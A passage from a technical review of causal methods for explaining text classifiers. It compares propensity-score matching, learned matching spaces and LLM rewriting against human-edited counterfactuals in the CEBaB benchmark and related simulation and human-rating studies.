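MCCE did about as well as the Causal Proxy Model without needing edited reviews. Gao and Chen attribute its advantage over the S-Learner to less bias from the hidden concepts, but the algebra suggests otherwise. Because the pseudo-concepts are orthogonal to the recorded concepts, ordinary least squares gives the recorded concepts the same weights whether or not the pseudo-concepts are included. The bias comes from the part of a hidden concept that correlates with the recorded ones, and MCCE removes this part when it constructs the pseudo-concepts. If food is missing from the toy corpus, the weight of service stays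 at 0.50 no matter how many pseudo-concepts the analyst adds.

The improvement probably comes from the subtraction of f(x). An explanation that compares a predicted output with an actual one includes any error in predicting f for that particular review. The pseudo-concepts contain information about the review's wording, so they can reduce this error without removing any confounding. (Both points are deductions, and Gao and Chen did not test them separately.)

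For Approx, the average error was the same with one concept hidden as with two, possibly because a single match is so noisy that the extra confounding hardly shows. Averaging over many matches would reduce the noise and might make the difference visible.

### What the target concept itself has changed

A text-based score uses everything in the text, including the consequences of the target concept. In Gat and colleagues' online consultation, a bad cough can cause a sore throat, which makes sore throat a mediator. Suppose that f gives the probability of some disease like this (all figures invented):

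f = 0.1 + 0.3 · Cough + 0.4 · Sore throat

Suppose also that 70% of patients with a bad cough have a sore throat, compared with 20% of other patients, and that coughing alone causes the difference. The total effect of the cough is then 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.50, and its direct effect is 0.30.

A cough predictor can use a sore throat as evidence of a cough. The closest-scoring match for a patient with a cough is then a patient with a sore throat but no cough, for whom f returns 0.5. Of the queries, 70% have a sore throat and an output of 0.8, so their estimated effect is 0.30. This is the direct effect, because the mediator is the same in the query and its match. The other 30% have an output of 0.4, and their estimated effect is −0.10 because the match has a sore throat and they don't. The average is 0.18, which is neither the total nor the direct effect.

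With a covariate-based score, the analyst can choose between the two effects by deciding whether to adjust for sore throat. If sore throat and cough also shared a cause, omitting sore throat would bring back confounding, so an analyst who wanted the total effect would have to record and adjust for that cause instead.

Rewriting gives a similar choice but isn't fully reliable. When Gat and colleagues told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other symptoms fixed, it did so. In a second prompt, they told it that a cough could affect a sore throat. One of the two rewrites they show reduced the sore throat to a slight soreness, while the other left it almost unchanged. They recommend generating several rewrites and suggest weighting them by how likely a sore throat is with a mild cough.

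### Where the concepts and the graph come from

An analyst has to know which concepts exist and how they are related before deciding what to hold fixed. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* that methods such as matching usually take their causal graph from a domain expert. They propose an automatic method that gets both the concepts and a graph from the language model under study.

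The model first classifies a set of texts. It then proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, working from small batches with examples from each class, and labels every text with those concepts. Next, it rewrites each text in a chain of 11 steps. At each step it tries to make each concept in turn more or less favorable to some class. A rewrite enters the dataset only if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. Finally, a causal discovery algorithm infers a graph from the labeled rewrites.

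Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to Gemini 2 Flash, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B. On synthetic patient descriptions, the models recovered the symptoms used to generate the data. On movie reviews, each model came up with its own concepts. The concepts that pointed directly to the prediction in the graph predicted it better than other sets of concepts did on average. For movie reviews, their accuracy was 0.84 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with an average of 0.78 for other sets, 0.80 against 0.77 for Gemini, and 0.80 against 0.75 for Qwen.

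However, this is the wrong kind of graph for choosing an adjustment set, because its arrows run from the text to the concepts the model detects, and from those to the prediction. Adjustment requires a graph of how the concepts came about and shaped the text. An arrow from cough to sore throat in the model's graph would mean that detecting a cough influences how the model assesses sore throat. It wouldn't show whether coughing causes sore throats, so it couldn't settle whether sore throat is a mediator.

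The list of concepts might be more useful, since a model may find a confounder that human annotators overlooked. But the method keeps only concepts that favor some classes over others in more than 1/n of the texts, where n is the number of classes. For positive and negative reviews, the threshold is half, so the method would drop price if only a third of reviews mentioned it, even if price had a large effect on f in those reviews. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also warn that they extracted the concepts only once and that the list may depend on how they batched the texts.

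The rewrites could also help matching by adding rare combinations, such as bad food with good service, to the candidate set. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues report that the rewrites introduced combinations absent from the original data, but did not use them for matching.

### The order-faithfulness theorem

Gat and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for methods that approximate counterfactual texts. It concerns whether a method ranks effects correctly, even if it gets their sizes wrong. If a company uses a model to screen job applicants, for example, it should know whether gender affects the model more than experience does. Write S(C₁) and S(C₂) for the effects that an explanation method estimates for two concept changes. The method is *order-faithful* if

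E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

where E is an average over possible datasets. (Toker and colleagues later turned this property into a measured score.)

The first part of the theorem states that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. By definition, an approximate counterfactual meets the assumption behind top-K matching: its output differs from the true counterfactual's output by an error ε that is zero on average. Averaging over texts removes ε, so the expected estimate equals the CaCE, and the expected estimates therefore have the same order as the true effects.

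The hard part is therefore meeting the definition, since drawing a match from the candidate set doesn't guarantee an average error of zero. That requires a complete adjustment set, accurate labels and comparable candidates for every query. In the toy corpus, the average error is zero for matching on food, +0.30 for random matching and −0.10 for the leaking predictor, so only matching on food meets the definition. Even with correct propensity scores, the error averages out only over many reviews. In the earlier example with ambiance, the query with good food has an expected error of −0.2 however many tied candidates the program uses. So the theorem can support a ranking of average effects, but not the ranking for one review.

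*TimeSAE* (2026), which explains time-series models, proves a version that instead guarantees the correct order if the errors are small enough compared with the true effects. Any two effects stay in the correct order if the gap between them is larger than their two errors combined. For instance, if service has an effect of 0.20 and ambiance 0.10, errors of up to 0.04 in each can't reverse them.

The second part of the theorem concerns *non-causal* methods, which Gat and colleagues define as functions of the texts, the model's outputs and the values of the target concept. For any process that generates texts, they construct a slightly different process and a new model f' for which a non-causal method ranks two effects wrongly.

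The toy weights show how the construction works. Food has an effect of 0.5 and service 0.2, so the difference is d = 0.3. Let H be a hidden property that is 1 for every review with bad food and 0 for every other review. The new model is

f'(x) = f(x) + 2d · [food is bad] − 2d · [H = 1]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. On every existing review the two extra terms cancel, so f' and f return the same outputs. A non-causal method therefore gives the same ranking as before, with food above service. But if someone improves the food and leaves H as it is, the bonus of 0.6 disappears while the penalty remains. The effect of food on f' is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is now below the effect of service. (The published formula has the signs of the two extra terms the other way around, which would increase the effect of food. Swapping them repairs the proof.)

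The text-based propensity score appears to be non-causal under this definition, because its predictor uses only texts and labels for the target concept, and the estimate then uses only the outputs of f. This is an inference, since Gat and colleagues don't classify the baseline. Elsewhere, they count matches in general among the approximate counterfactuals. Both descriptions can hold only if this baseline's errors don't average out to zero.

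Matching on all the recorded concepts would also fail in the constructed example, although it uses more information than the definition allows. H is 0 in every review with good food, so a query with bad food can't get a match that shares its value of H. The estimated effect of food would still be 0.5, when the true effect on f' is −0.1. A careful rewrite of the query could get the right answer, because it changes the text instead of reusing an existing one. For example, if H were a line that one website adds to its reviews, an editor could change the description of the food from bad to good and leave the line alone.

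The second part proves that failures exist but doesn't show how common they are. In the original toy corpus, the raw difference is 0.62 for food and 0.50 for service. Both are too large, but their order is right, and with these proportions it would be right for any weights of food and service. Adding a third concept can make the order wrong. If a concept unrelated to the other two had a true effect of 0.30, it should rank above service, but the raw difference would put it below. The leaking predictor can instead rank service too low. It estimates the effect of service as 0.10, so an unrelated concept with a true effect of 0.15 would wrongly rank above it.

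## Simulations and human ratings of matched texts

Researchers have tested text matching by simulating data with a known effect and by asking people to judge the matched pairs. In most of these tests, the treatment comes from a record outside the text, such as a hospital database, and the text contains only confounders. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review, describes two such cases. The text can be a proxy for an unmeasured confounder, as when a doctor's notes contain clues to a patient's income, or its language can itself be the confounder.

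Explaining a classifier is different because the target concept is in the text and helped to shape it. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2021) warns that text is hard to match on when the treatment has influenced it. *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020) advises against using its own method on such text. Success in these tests is therefore weak evidence for the text-based score, but failure is more informative. If a score fails to capture a confounder when the text doesn't mention the treatment, there is little reason to expect it to do better on reviews that describe the service.

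The outcomes also differ, since a patient's recovery doesn't depend on how a nurse worded the notes, while a classifier's output depends only on the wording. A difference in style within a matched pair may therefore be harmless in these tests and still change the output of f.

### Planted effects

Wood-Doughty and colleagues use the example of whether vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. The mother's age and socioeconomic status affect both the deficiency and the complication. Her age is on record, but an analyst can only infer her status from the doctor's notes. In the simulated data, the deficiency raises the probability of the complication by 0.10, but an analyst who ignores status estimates −0.10. A method that uses the notes and still has an error of 0.20 therefore does no better than ignoring status.

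The notes came from three generators:

- a trivial one, which draws 16 words from a vocabulary of 16
- a topic model trained on 250,000 documents, which produces plausible vocabulary in no particular order
- DistilGPT-2, a small version of the language model GPT-2, which continues one of 60 sentence openings such as "The person was known for"

Two settings control how much a patient's status affects the notes. One determines how far the preferred words differ between high and low status, and the other how strongly the generator favors them. At high settings, GPT-2's output stops making sense. When set to favor "her", "magic" and "ability", it produced "her ability one ability her magic". To keep the settings interpretable, Wood-Doughty and colleagues measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict status from the notes. On GPT-2 text, the accuracy ranged from 54% to 85%.

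The simulations compared four estimators on datasets of 10,000 records. *Propensity matching* predicted the treatment from age and word counts with logistic regression, then matched on the predicted probability. *Representation matching* compared patients directly by age and the similarity of the topics in their notes. *Weighting* used the same propensity model but reweighted the patients instead of pairing them. *Measurement-error correction* trained a classifier on labeled notes to predict status, then corrected the estimate for the classifier's error rate. The table gives the smallest and largest average error of the two matching methods across the settings.

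| Text | Representation matching | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|
| 16-word vocabulary | 0.01–0.19 | 0.05–0.17 |
| Topic model | 0.12–0.20 | 0.07–0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.10–0.17 |

On GPT-2 text, propensity matching removed at most half of the bias, representation matching removed hardly any, and weighting had errors of 0.09 to 0.20. Weighting did worse than ignoring the notes on topic-model text with a weak signal. Propensity matching's error stayed at 0.05 on the trivial text, even when the words revealed status perfectly. The paper doesn't explain this, and its discussion says matching gives a perfect estimate in this setting.

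Only the measurement-error correction came close to zero on all three kinds of text, and it needs notes labeled for status. An analyst with at least 200 complete, labeled records can do about as well by estimating the effect from those records and ignoring the text. With restaurant reviews, the equivalent would be adjusting for predicted food quality and correcting for the food predictor's mistakes. But the correction assumes that these mistakes don't depend on the treatment, and a food predictor that relies on words about service violates this assumption.

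### Accuracy is a poor guide

A more accurate treatment classifier did not reliably give a better estimate. For propensity matching, higher classifier accuracy went with slightly smaller estimation errors on the trivial text (correlation −0.23) and topic-model text (−0.14), but with larger errors on GPT-2 text (+0.11). Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that the classifier had overfitted, moving away from the true propensity score as it got better at predicting the treatment.

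A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the errors. The results also cluster by which of four sets of underlying probabilities generated the data, so the correlation may reflect differences between those sets. The results only weakly suggest that higher accuracy increases error, but they are good evidence that accuracy can't be used to choose a propensity model. For the measurement-error correction, whose classifier predicts the confounder instead of the treatment, the correlation was consistently −0.57 or −0.58.

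Weld, West and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounders with Text*, show more clearly why accuracy misleads. They took the posting histories of real Reddit and Twitter users, divided them at random into two classes, and marked one class by inserting invented posts, for example about a serious illness. In the basic version, 90% of the marked class and 10% of the other receive the treatment. The treatment raises the probability of the outcome by 0.8 in the marked class and has no effect in the other, so the average effect is 0.4. A raw comparison of treated and untreated users would give only 0.08.

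Even the true propensity score predicts treatment correctly only 90% of the time in this simulation, because treatment is partly random. When Weld and colleagues raised the treated share of the marked class to 95%, the classifiers became more accurate but the effect estimates got worse, because the treated and untreated groups overlapped less. They conclude that high accuracy is often a sign that the two groups are too different to compare.

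A set of 648 experiments tested nine propensity models. Eight combined word counts or topics with logistic regression or a small neural network, and the ninth was SHERBERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted to long histories. In a placebo test, the treatment helped one class and harmed the other by the same amount, so the true average effect was zero. Only SHERBERT gave a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and only when the propensity scores were used to sort users into strata.

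Topic features usually did worst. When the marked users' histories contained a single invented post among about 40 real ones, adjusting for topics was no better than not adjusting. The topic model compresses the text without using the treatment, so it can easily drop a rare but important signal. SHERBERT did best with 3,200 training users but did worse than simple word counts when there were fewer. The choice of text features mattered more than the choice between weighting, stratifying and matching.

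### Combining topics with a score

Roberts and colleagues studied how censorship affects social media users in China by looking for pairs of near-identical posts of which censors had removed only one. They explain that the propensity score alone is unsuitable for this because matching on it can pair a post about a protest with a pornographic post if the two are equally likely to be censored. The theory allows this, but a reader checking the pairs can't tell whether such a match is a normal result or a sign that the model has failed.

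Their method, *topical inverse regression matching* (TIRM), requires matched texts to agree on their topics and on a *projection*, a number measuring how strongly a text's words point to the treatment beyond what its topics already show. To make the two groups comparable, the program estimates the topics of untreated texts as though they had been treated. It then divides topics and projection into bins and uses coarsened exact matching.

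To test it, Roberts and colleagues simulated the treatment and outcome for 3,201 real articles on international relations. The hidden confounder was whether research assistants had coded an article as quantitative. Quantitative articles had a 10% chance of treatment and the others 25%. The true effect was −0.2. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated datasets. Coverage again refers to 95% confidence intervals.

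| Matching on | Bias | Mean squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and projection | −0.022 | 0.0010 | 83% |
| Topics only | −0.034 | 0.0014 | 55% |
| Projection only | −0.032 | 0.0031 | 46% |
| Nothing | −0.113 | 0.0130 | 0% |

Topics and the projection each removed about 70% of the bias on their own. They differ in how much the estimates varied from one dataset to the next. Subtracting the squared bias from the mean squared error gives a standard deviation of about 0.017 for topics and 0.046 for the projection. Pairs with similar projections were about as good on average but much noisier, as one would expect if they often differ in other ways. (The projection is not quite a propensity score, since it leaves out what the topics say about the treatment.)

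Combining the two gave the smallest error but kept only about 1,450 articles, compared with 2,690 for the projection alone. In the censorship data, where the true effect is unknown, matching on the projection alone also left large differences in topic between censored and uncensored posts.

### What readers prefer

People can judge how well two texts match by reading them, which is hardly possible with two rows of medical measurements. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2020) start from the premise that propensity scores produce "incomparable matches" on text, and they had people rate the results of many matching methods. The goal was to find pairs that covered the same story among 3,361 news articles from Fox News and CNN.

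Mozer and colleagues combined 26 ways of representing a text with five distance measures, including the difference in estimated propensity scores. The resulting 130 procedures produced 30,647 different pairs. About nine people rated each of 505 sampled pairs from 0 to 10, where 5 meant different but similar events and 7 meant the same event. A statistical model then predicted ratings for the remaining pairs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings of a separate set of pairs.

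Cosine similarity compares the proportions of words or topics in two texts. It beat the other four distance measures, including the propensity score, for every representation that did not itself include the propensity score. It worked best on word counts, where one procedure found 582 pairs with an average rating of 7.06. TIRM did less well, and its results depended heavily on its bins. With ten topics and two bins it found 1,605 pairs with an average rating of 1.41. With 30 topics and three bins the average rating rose to 5.69, but it found only 50 pairs.

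Shared words are a good sign that two news articles cover the same story, because names such as "AirAsia" rarely appear in unrelated articles. They are a worse guide for restaurant reviews. Matching on word counts would pair the lobster review with "Awful lobster and decor, but friendly waiter" rather than with the review that praises the pizza and the atmosphere, although only the pizza review agrees with it on food and ambiance. Mozer and colleagues recommend that researchers run their own rating study for each new use. For a classifier, raters would have to judge whether two reviews agree on everything except the target concept, rather than how similar they are overall.

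Mozer and colleagues also compared text matching with propensity matching on 2,401 intensive-care patients with sepsis, some of whom received a heart ultrasound. The propensity score used only numerical data such as lab results. Text matching also required similar propensity scores, but chose among the eligible patients by the similarity of their nursing notes. Before matching, the heart drug Lasix appeared in the notes of 10% of patients who had the ultrasound and 28% of those who didn't. Propensity matching hardly reduced this gap, whereas adding the notes reduced it considerably. This is consistent with the theorem, because the score wasn't based on the notes. The better balance made little difference to the estimated gain in survival, which was 4.8 percentage points with propensity matching and 5.0 with the notes, each with a standard error of about 2.

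Zhang, Kennard and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Matching with Text Embeddings*, gave both methods the same information. They studied how hiding authors' names from reviewers affected papers' scores at a machine-learning conference, which let reviewers see the names in 2017 but not in 2018. A language model for scientific papers turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding. One method matched papers whose embeddings were close. The other used the embeddings to estimate propensity scores, divided those scores into five ranges, and matched papers within the same range.

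For each of 100 papers from 2017, three judges chose the most similar of three 2018 papers without knowing which method had selected which:

| Source of the match | Share of preferences |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 70% |
| Propensity score | 17% |
| Random choice | 13% |

The judges, three of the paper's own authors, saw only the titles and agreed only moderately with each other, but the gap is still large. The propensity score did little better than chance because about 95% of the papers fell into the same score range, so matching within that range was nearly random.

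The propensity estimate may still be accurate despite the judges' preference. The propensity model identified a paper's year with 62% accuracy, slightly worse than the 65% from always guessing 2018. If the embeddings contain so little information about the year, the papers' topics can't have confounded the comparison much, and random pairs would be fine for estimating the average effect. However, a more flexible model might have found differences that logistic regression missed. The propensity estimate was −0.26 points on a ten-point scale, almost the same as the raw difference of −0.25, while embedding matching gave −0.17. Nobody knows the true effect, so we can't tell which estimate is closest.

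*CausalCite* (2023) applies the same idea to the influence of scientific papers. It encodes papers with a large language model and matches them by cosine similarity, on the grounds that ordinary matching can't handle a confounder as complex as a paper's content.

### Where simulations and readers agree

In simulations by Wood-Doughty and colleagues, propensity matching beat representation matching on the more realistic texts, but human readers preferred pairs chosen by direct similarity. Differences in how the studies measured similarity explain most of this apparent conflict. The representation matching in the simulations compared topics, which also did poorly in other studies. Topic representations lost the planted signal in the experiments by Weld and colleagues, and the best topic-based procedure of Mozer and colleagues scored 6.4, compared with 7.2 for the best one based on word counts.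 Readers preferred methods that retained more of the text.

Matching on direct similarity works only if the representation contains the confounder. A propensity model learns which words go with the treatment, so it can pick up a signal that a general summary would drop, but it ignores every other difference between two texts. Readers notice those differences at once, and in the simulation by Roberts and colleagues they add noise, which matters most when explaining a single review.

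Both the simulations and the human ratings therefore favor matching single texts by direct similarity, with the propensity score at most as an additional requirement. Combining the two gave Roberts and colleagues their smallest error and Mozer and colleagues their best balance on the sepsis data. For explaining a classifier, the additional score would have to be based on covariates, because hardly any pairs of texts have similar text-based scores.

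## Experiments with rewritten reviews and tweets

Comparing two similar texts can still give a wrong estimate of a concept's effect on a classifier. Checking the estimate requires counterfactual texts, so Abraham and colleagues paid people to write them for CEBaB (2022), a dataset of nearly 10,000 pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. In 2023, Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to compare propensity matching with nine other methods. Propensity matching came last, slightly behind choosing matches at random.

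### Reviews and their edited versions

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking website OpenTable. They gave each worker a review and a goal, such as making the service negative or removing any sign of what it was like. The worker rewrote the review to meet the goal and kept everything else the same. These edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labeled every text for each of the four concepts, and five rated it from one to five stars. A label counted if at least three of the five agreed. By this standard, 99% of the edits met their goal, and 88% of the texts had an agreed star rating.

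Two versions of the same review form an *edit pair* if their labels differ for only one concept. The average difference in star ratings within these pairs shows how the concept affects human raters, and the average difference in a classifier's output shows how it affects the classifier. This table gives both effects, in stars, when the concept's label changes from negative to positive. The classifier is BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the star rating.

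| Concept | Effect on human raters | Effect on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT responded to service about 45% more strongly than people did. An explanation of BERT should therefore report an effect of 1.42 stars, even though 0.98 better describes how people judge restaurants. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT on only one version of each review so that it couldn't learn the effects directly from the pairs.

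The edits are an imperfect standard. In one pair from the dataset, a worker asked to convey negative ambiance wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The second version, which was supposed to leave the ambiance unknown, reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Raters gave the first text one star and the second five. The pair therefore records a four-star gain from not mentioning the ambiance, even though the edit reversed the whole verdict.

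Abraham and colleagues also collected 176 pairs of edits that started from the same review and had the same goal. In most pairs, the final ratings of the two edits differed by at most one star. Even a perfect explanation method would therefore show some error on CEBaB, because the edit used as the right answer is only one of several reasonable ones.

### Three measures of error

Let y be the difference between f's output for the human edit and its output for the original review, and let e be the effect that an explanation method estimates for the same change. Both are lists of five numbers, one for each star rating. CEBaB compares them in three ways:

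Euclidean distance = ‖y − e‖

cosine distance = 1 − (y · e) / (‖y‖ ‖e‖)

norm difference = | ‖y‖ − ‖e‖ |

Here ‖y‖ is the length of y, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the estimated and true effects. It is 0 if they have the same direction, 1 if their directions are unrelated and 2 if they are exactly opposite. The norm difference compares only their sizes, and Euclidean distance depends on both direction and size.

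Suppose the edit takes probability away from the two-, three- and four-star ratings and adds it to five stars, so that y = (0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, 0.4). Its length is 0.47. Three wrong estimates would get these errors:

| Estimate | Euclidean | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| half the true effect | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| the true effect with every sign reversed | 0.94 | 2 | 0 |
| no effect at all | 0.47 | undefined | 0.47 |

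The second estimate has a perfect norm difference even though its direction is as wrong as possible, so the norm difference alone can't show whether an estimate is accurate.

All three measures compare the estimate with the edit separately for each review, before any averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. This matters for propensity matching because its theorem concerns only averages. In the earlier example with food and ambiance, the error on CEBaB's measures would be 0.4 even though the average effect was right. Abraham and colleagues chose to compare individual reviews because they think the most practical question is why a model gave its output for an actual input. Neither they nor Gat and colleagues tested how well the methods estimate average effects.

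Gat and colleagues calculated the mean error for each of the 24 changes and then averaged those means, so rare changes count as much as common ones. In the whole of CEBaB, 1,316 edit pairs differ in whether the food is negative or unknown, but only 208 differ in this way for noise.

### A simple baseline against established methods

Abraham and colleagues wanted to compare the leading explanation methods of the time. They included a simple baseline called Approx (short for approximate counterfactual), which matches reviews exactly on predicted concepts and was also used in later studies. If several original reviews have the right combination of concepts, Approx picks one at random.

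These are the errors for BERT, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds:

| Method | Euclidean | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner (regression on the concepts) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP (raw difference) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
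| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random numbers | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

INLP finds the directions in a model's internal representation that reveal a concept and removes them one by one. ConceptSHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among concepts.

Abraham and colleagues called Approx the best method for both the direction and the size of the effects, which is a little generous. Approx was clearly best on size and roughly tied with INLP on direction, but S-Learner had a lower Euclidean error for BERT and the three other classifiers they tested. For GPT-2, S-Learner matched or beat Approx on all three measures. Still, using a randomly chosen review with the right concepts worked better than most of the specialized methods, several of which need access to the model's internals.

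The comparison wasn't entirely even. Approx and S-Learner are given the change to explain and the other concepts, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP are given neither. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept from the text, not of changing it, for example from bad service to good.

TCAV's cosine error of 1.00 and nearly equal errors on the other two measures suggest that its estimates are close to zero. If so, its Euclidean error of 0.82 should be about the average size of the true effects, and answering "no effect" for every review would also score about 0.8. This is a deduction from the averages. Approx did no better than that on Euclidean error, because a single real review differs from the ideal counterfactual in so many small ways that the noise is about as large as the effect. Approx does better on cosine error because its estimates usually point in the right direction.

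### The rivals of propensity matching

Gat and colleagues kept Approx and dropped the seven other methods, saying Approx had beaten them all. One of the seven, S-Learner, had done about as well as Approx. Gat and colleagues then added three rewriting methods and several ways of matching.

Two of the rewriting methods used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). One prompt contained only the instruction, and the other also included three examples of human edits. Each target concept needs its own three examples, so explaining all four concepts takes only twelve edits. The third method fine-tuned T5, a much smaller language model, on CEBaB's pairs of original and edited reviews.

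The simplest matching method picks a random candidate. It still uses some information, because every candidate already has the target value. For example, a random match for a complaint about the waiter is a review that describes good service, so the estimated effect will usually have the right sign.

Three methods chose the candidate with the most similar embedding. The first took its embeddings from RoBERTa without further training. The second used a *sentence transformer*, a network trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The third fine-tuned the sentence transformer to predict star ratings.

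Gat and colleagues' own matching method trains an embedding specifically for explaining one concept. For each training review, it uses four sets of texts. For the lobster review and a change to good service, the sets look like this:

| Set | How the texts differ from the query | Example |
|---|---|---|
| counterfactuals | ChatGPT changed only the service | the same review with a friendly waiter |
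| valid matches | real reviews with good service and the same values for the other concepts | the review praising the pizza, service and atmosphere |
| wrong rewrites | ChatGPT changed a different concept | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| wrong matches | real reviews that differ in another concept | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

Training should place the query closest to the counterfactuals, then the valid matches, then the wrong rewrites, with the wrong matches farthest away. The training objective is a *contrastive loss*, which compares a set that should be near the query with one that should be farther away:

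loss = −log { Σ₊ exp(s/τ) / [Σ₊ exp(s/τ) + Σ₋ exp(s/τ)] }

Here s is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the query and another text. The sum Σ₊ runs over the set that should be near, and Σ₋ over the other set. The constant τ, which Gat and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. If a valid match has a similarity of 0.8 and a wrong match 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the network to correct the order. Four sets make six pairs, so the full objective has six such terms.

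The language model is necessary only during training.

### Results on restaurant reviews

Gat and colleagues explained five models: fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, and two sizes of Llama 2 that rated the reviews from a prompt, without fine-tuning. The first three columns of the table give the errors with one match or rewrite per query, averaged over the five models. The last two columns give the mean of the three measures for K = 1 and K = 10.

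| Method | Euclidean | Cosine | Norm difference | Mean, K = 1 | Mean, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, fine-tuned T5 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting, ChatGPT with examples | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewriting, ChatGPT without examples | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching space | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
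| RoBERTa embeddings | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Sentence embeddings tuned on stars | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random match | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity matching | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Propensity matching did worse than random matching for all five models on all three measures, both with one match and with ten. These 30 comparisons are far from independent, because all five models shared the same pairs of reviews and an unlucky set of pairs would have affected every model.

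Gat and colleagues report no standard errors, confidence intervals or significance tests for this comparison. Abraham and colleagues had found that Approx's errors varied by only about 0.01 between training runs of the same classifier, less than the 0.04 gap between propensity and random matching. But that variation comes from retraining the classifier, and a different sample of reviews could easily have changed the results more. These results are not enough to conclude that the text-based score is worse than random choice. Still, the score brought no visible benefit, while four other matching methods clearly did better than random choice.

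Gat and colleagues don't explain the result, noting only that the matching baselines other than random and propensity matching performed similarly. Poor overlap and unbalanced concepts are plausible causes, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The problem doesn't seem specific to classifiers that had learned the correlations in CEBaB, since the gap was about the same for the Llama models, which had no training on these reviews.

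Measured against the "no effect" answer, the result looks even worse. For BERT, propensity matching had a Euclidean error of 0.99 with one match and 0.80 with ten. If the true effects have an average size of about 0.8, as TCAV's scores suggest, a single propensity match was worse than assuming that the concept made no difference, and ten matches were about as good. (The two experiments trained BERT separately, so this comparison is approximate.)

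Matching on the embeddings tuned on star ratings gave one of the lowest Euclidean errors among the simple matching methods, but a higher cosine error than random matching. A network that has learned to predict stars gives similar embeddings to reviews with similar ratings. The closest match for a four-star review is then probably another four-star review, so the estimated effect is close to zero. Small estimates keep the Euclidean error low but are a poor guide to the direction of the effect. Choosing matches by something close to the outcome can cause this problem, and Stuart warned medical researchers not to do it.

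Approx may have had a small advantage in this comparison. It sometimes finds no match, and Gat and colleagues don't say how they treated those queries. If they excluded them, Approx's average covers only reviews with fairly common combinations, while the propensity average also includes the difficult ones.

### Why rewriting did so well

Rewriting had about half the error of the best matching method, partly because it solves an easier problem. The rewritten review keeps the same restaurant, dishes, length and style, so f's outputs for the rewrite and the human edit differ only where the two editors made different choices. This is a real advantage of rewriting, not an accident of the test, because the definition of the individual effect requires that background to stay the same.

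The benchmark also favors rewriting in a less fundamental way, because its correct answers are themselves human edits. T5 was trained on edits by workers in the same project and could have learned to make the same kinds of edits, such as changing a single adjective instead of describing a different evening. This may explain some of its small lead over ChatGPT. If a happier diner would have written a quite different review, neither the human edit nor the rewrite would reflect that, and their agreement would make the rewrite look more accurate than it is.

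Matching can compete with rewriting when the candidate set contains the right text. Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the candidate set and reran their learned matching method. Its mean error dropped from 0.52 to 0.09, well below that of any rewriting method. No analyst would have these edits in practice, but the experiment shows that matching in the learned space can find a good counterfactual when one is available, and that most of the method's error comes from a shortage of suitable candidates.

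A second experiment showed that the details of the training objective hardly matter when the candidates are ordinary reviews. When Gat and colleagues removed each of the four sets in turn, the Euclidean error stayed between 0.65 and 0.67. Training only on real reviews gave an error of 0.66, as did training only on generated texts. Either source is evidently enough to make the network sensitive to the concepts.

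The differences appeared when they added wrong rewrites to the candidates as decoys. The full method's error was then 0.70, compared with 0.81 for the version trained without valid matches and 0.83 for the version trained without wrong rewrites. Those two versions had learned to prefer any text that resembled the query, even if the wrong concept had changed. Anyone who adds generated reviews to a candidate set would need to guard against this.

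### One match or ten

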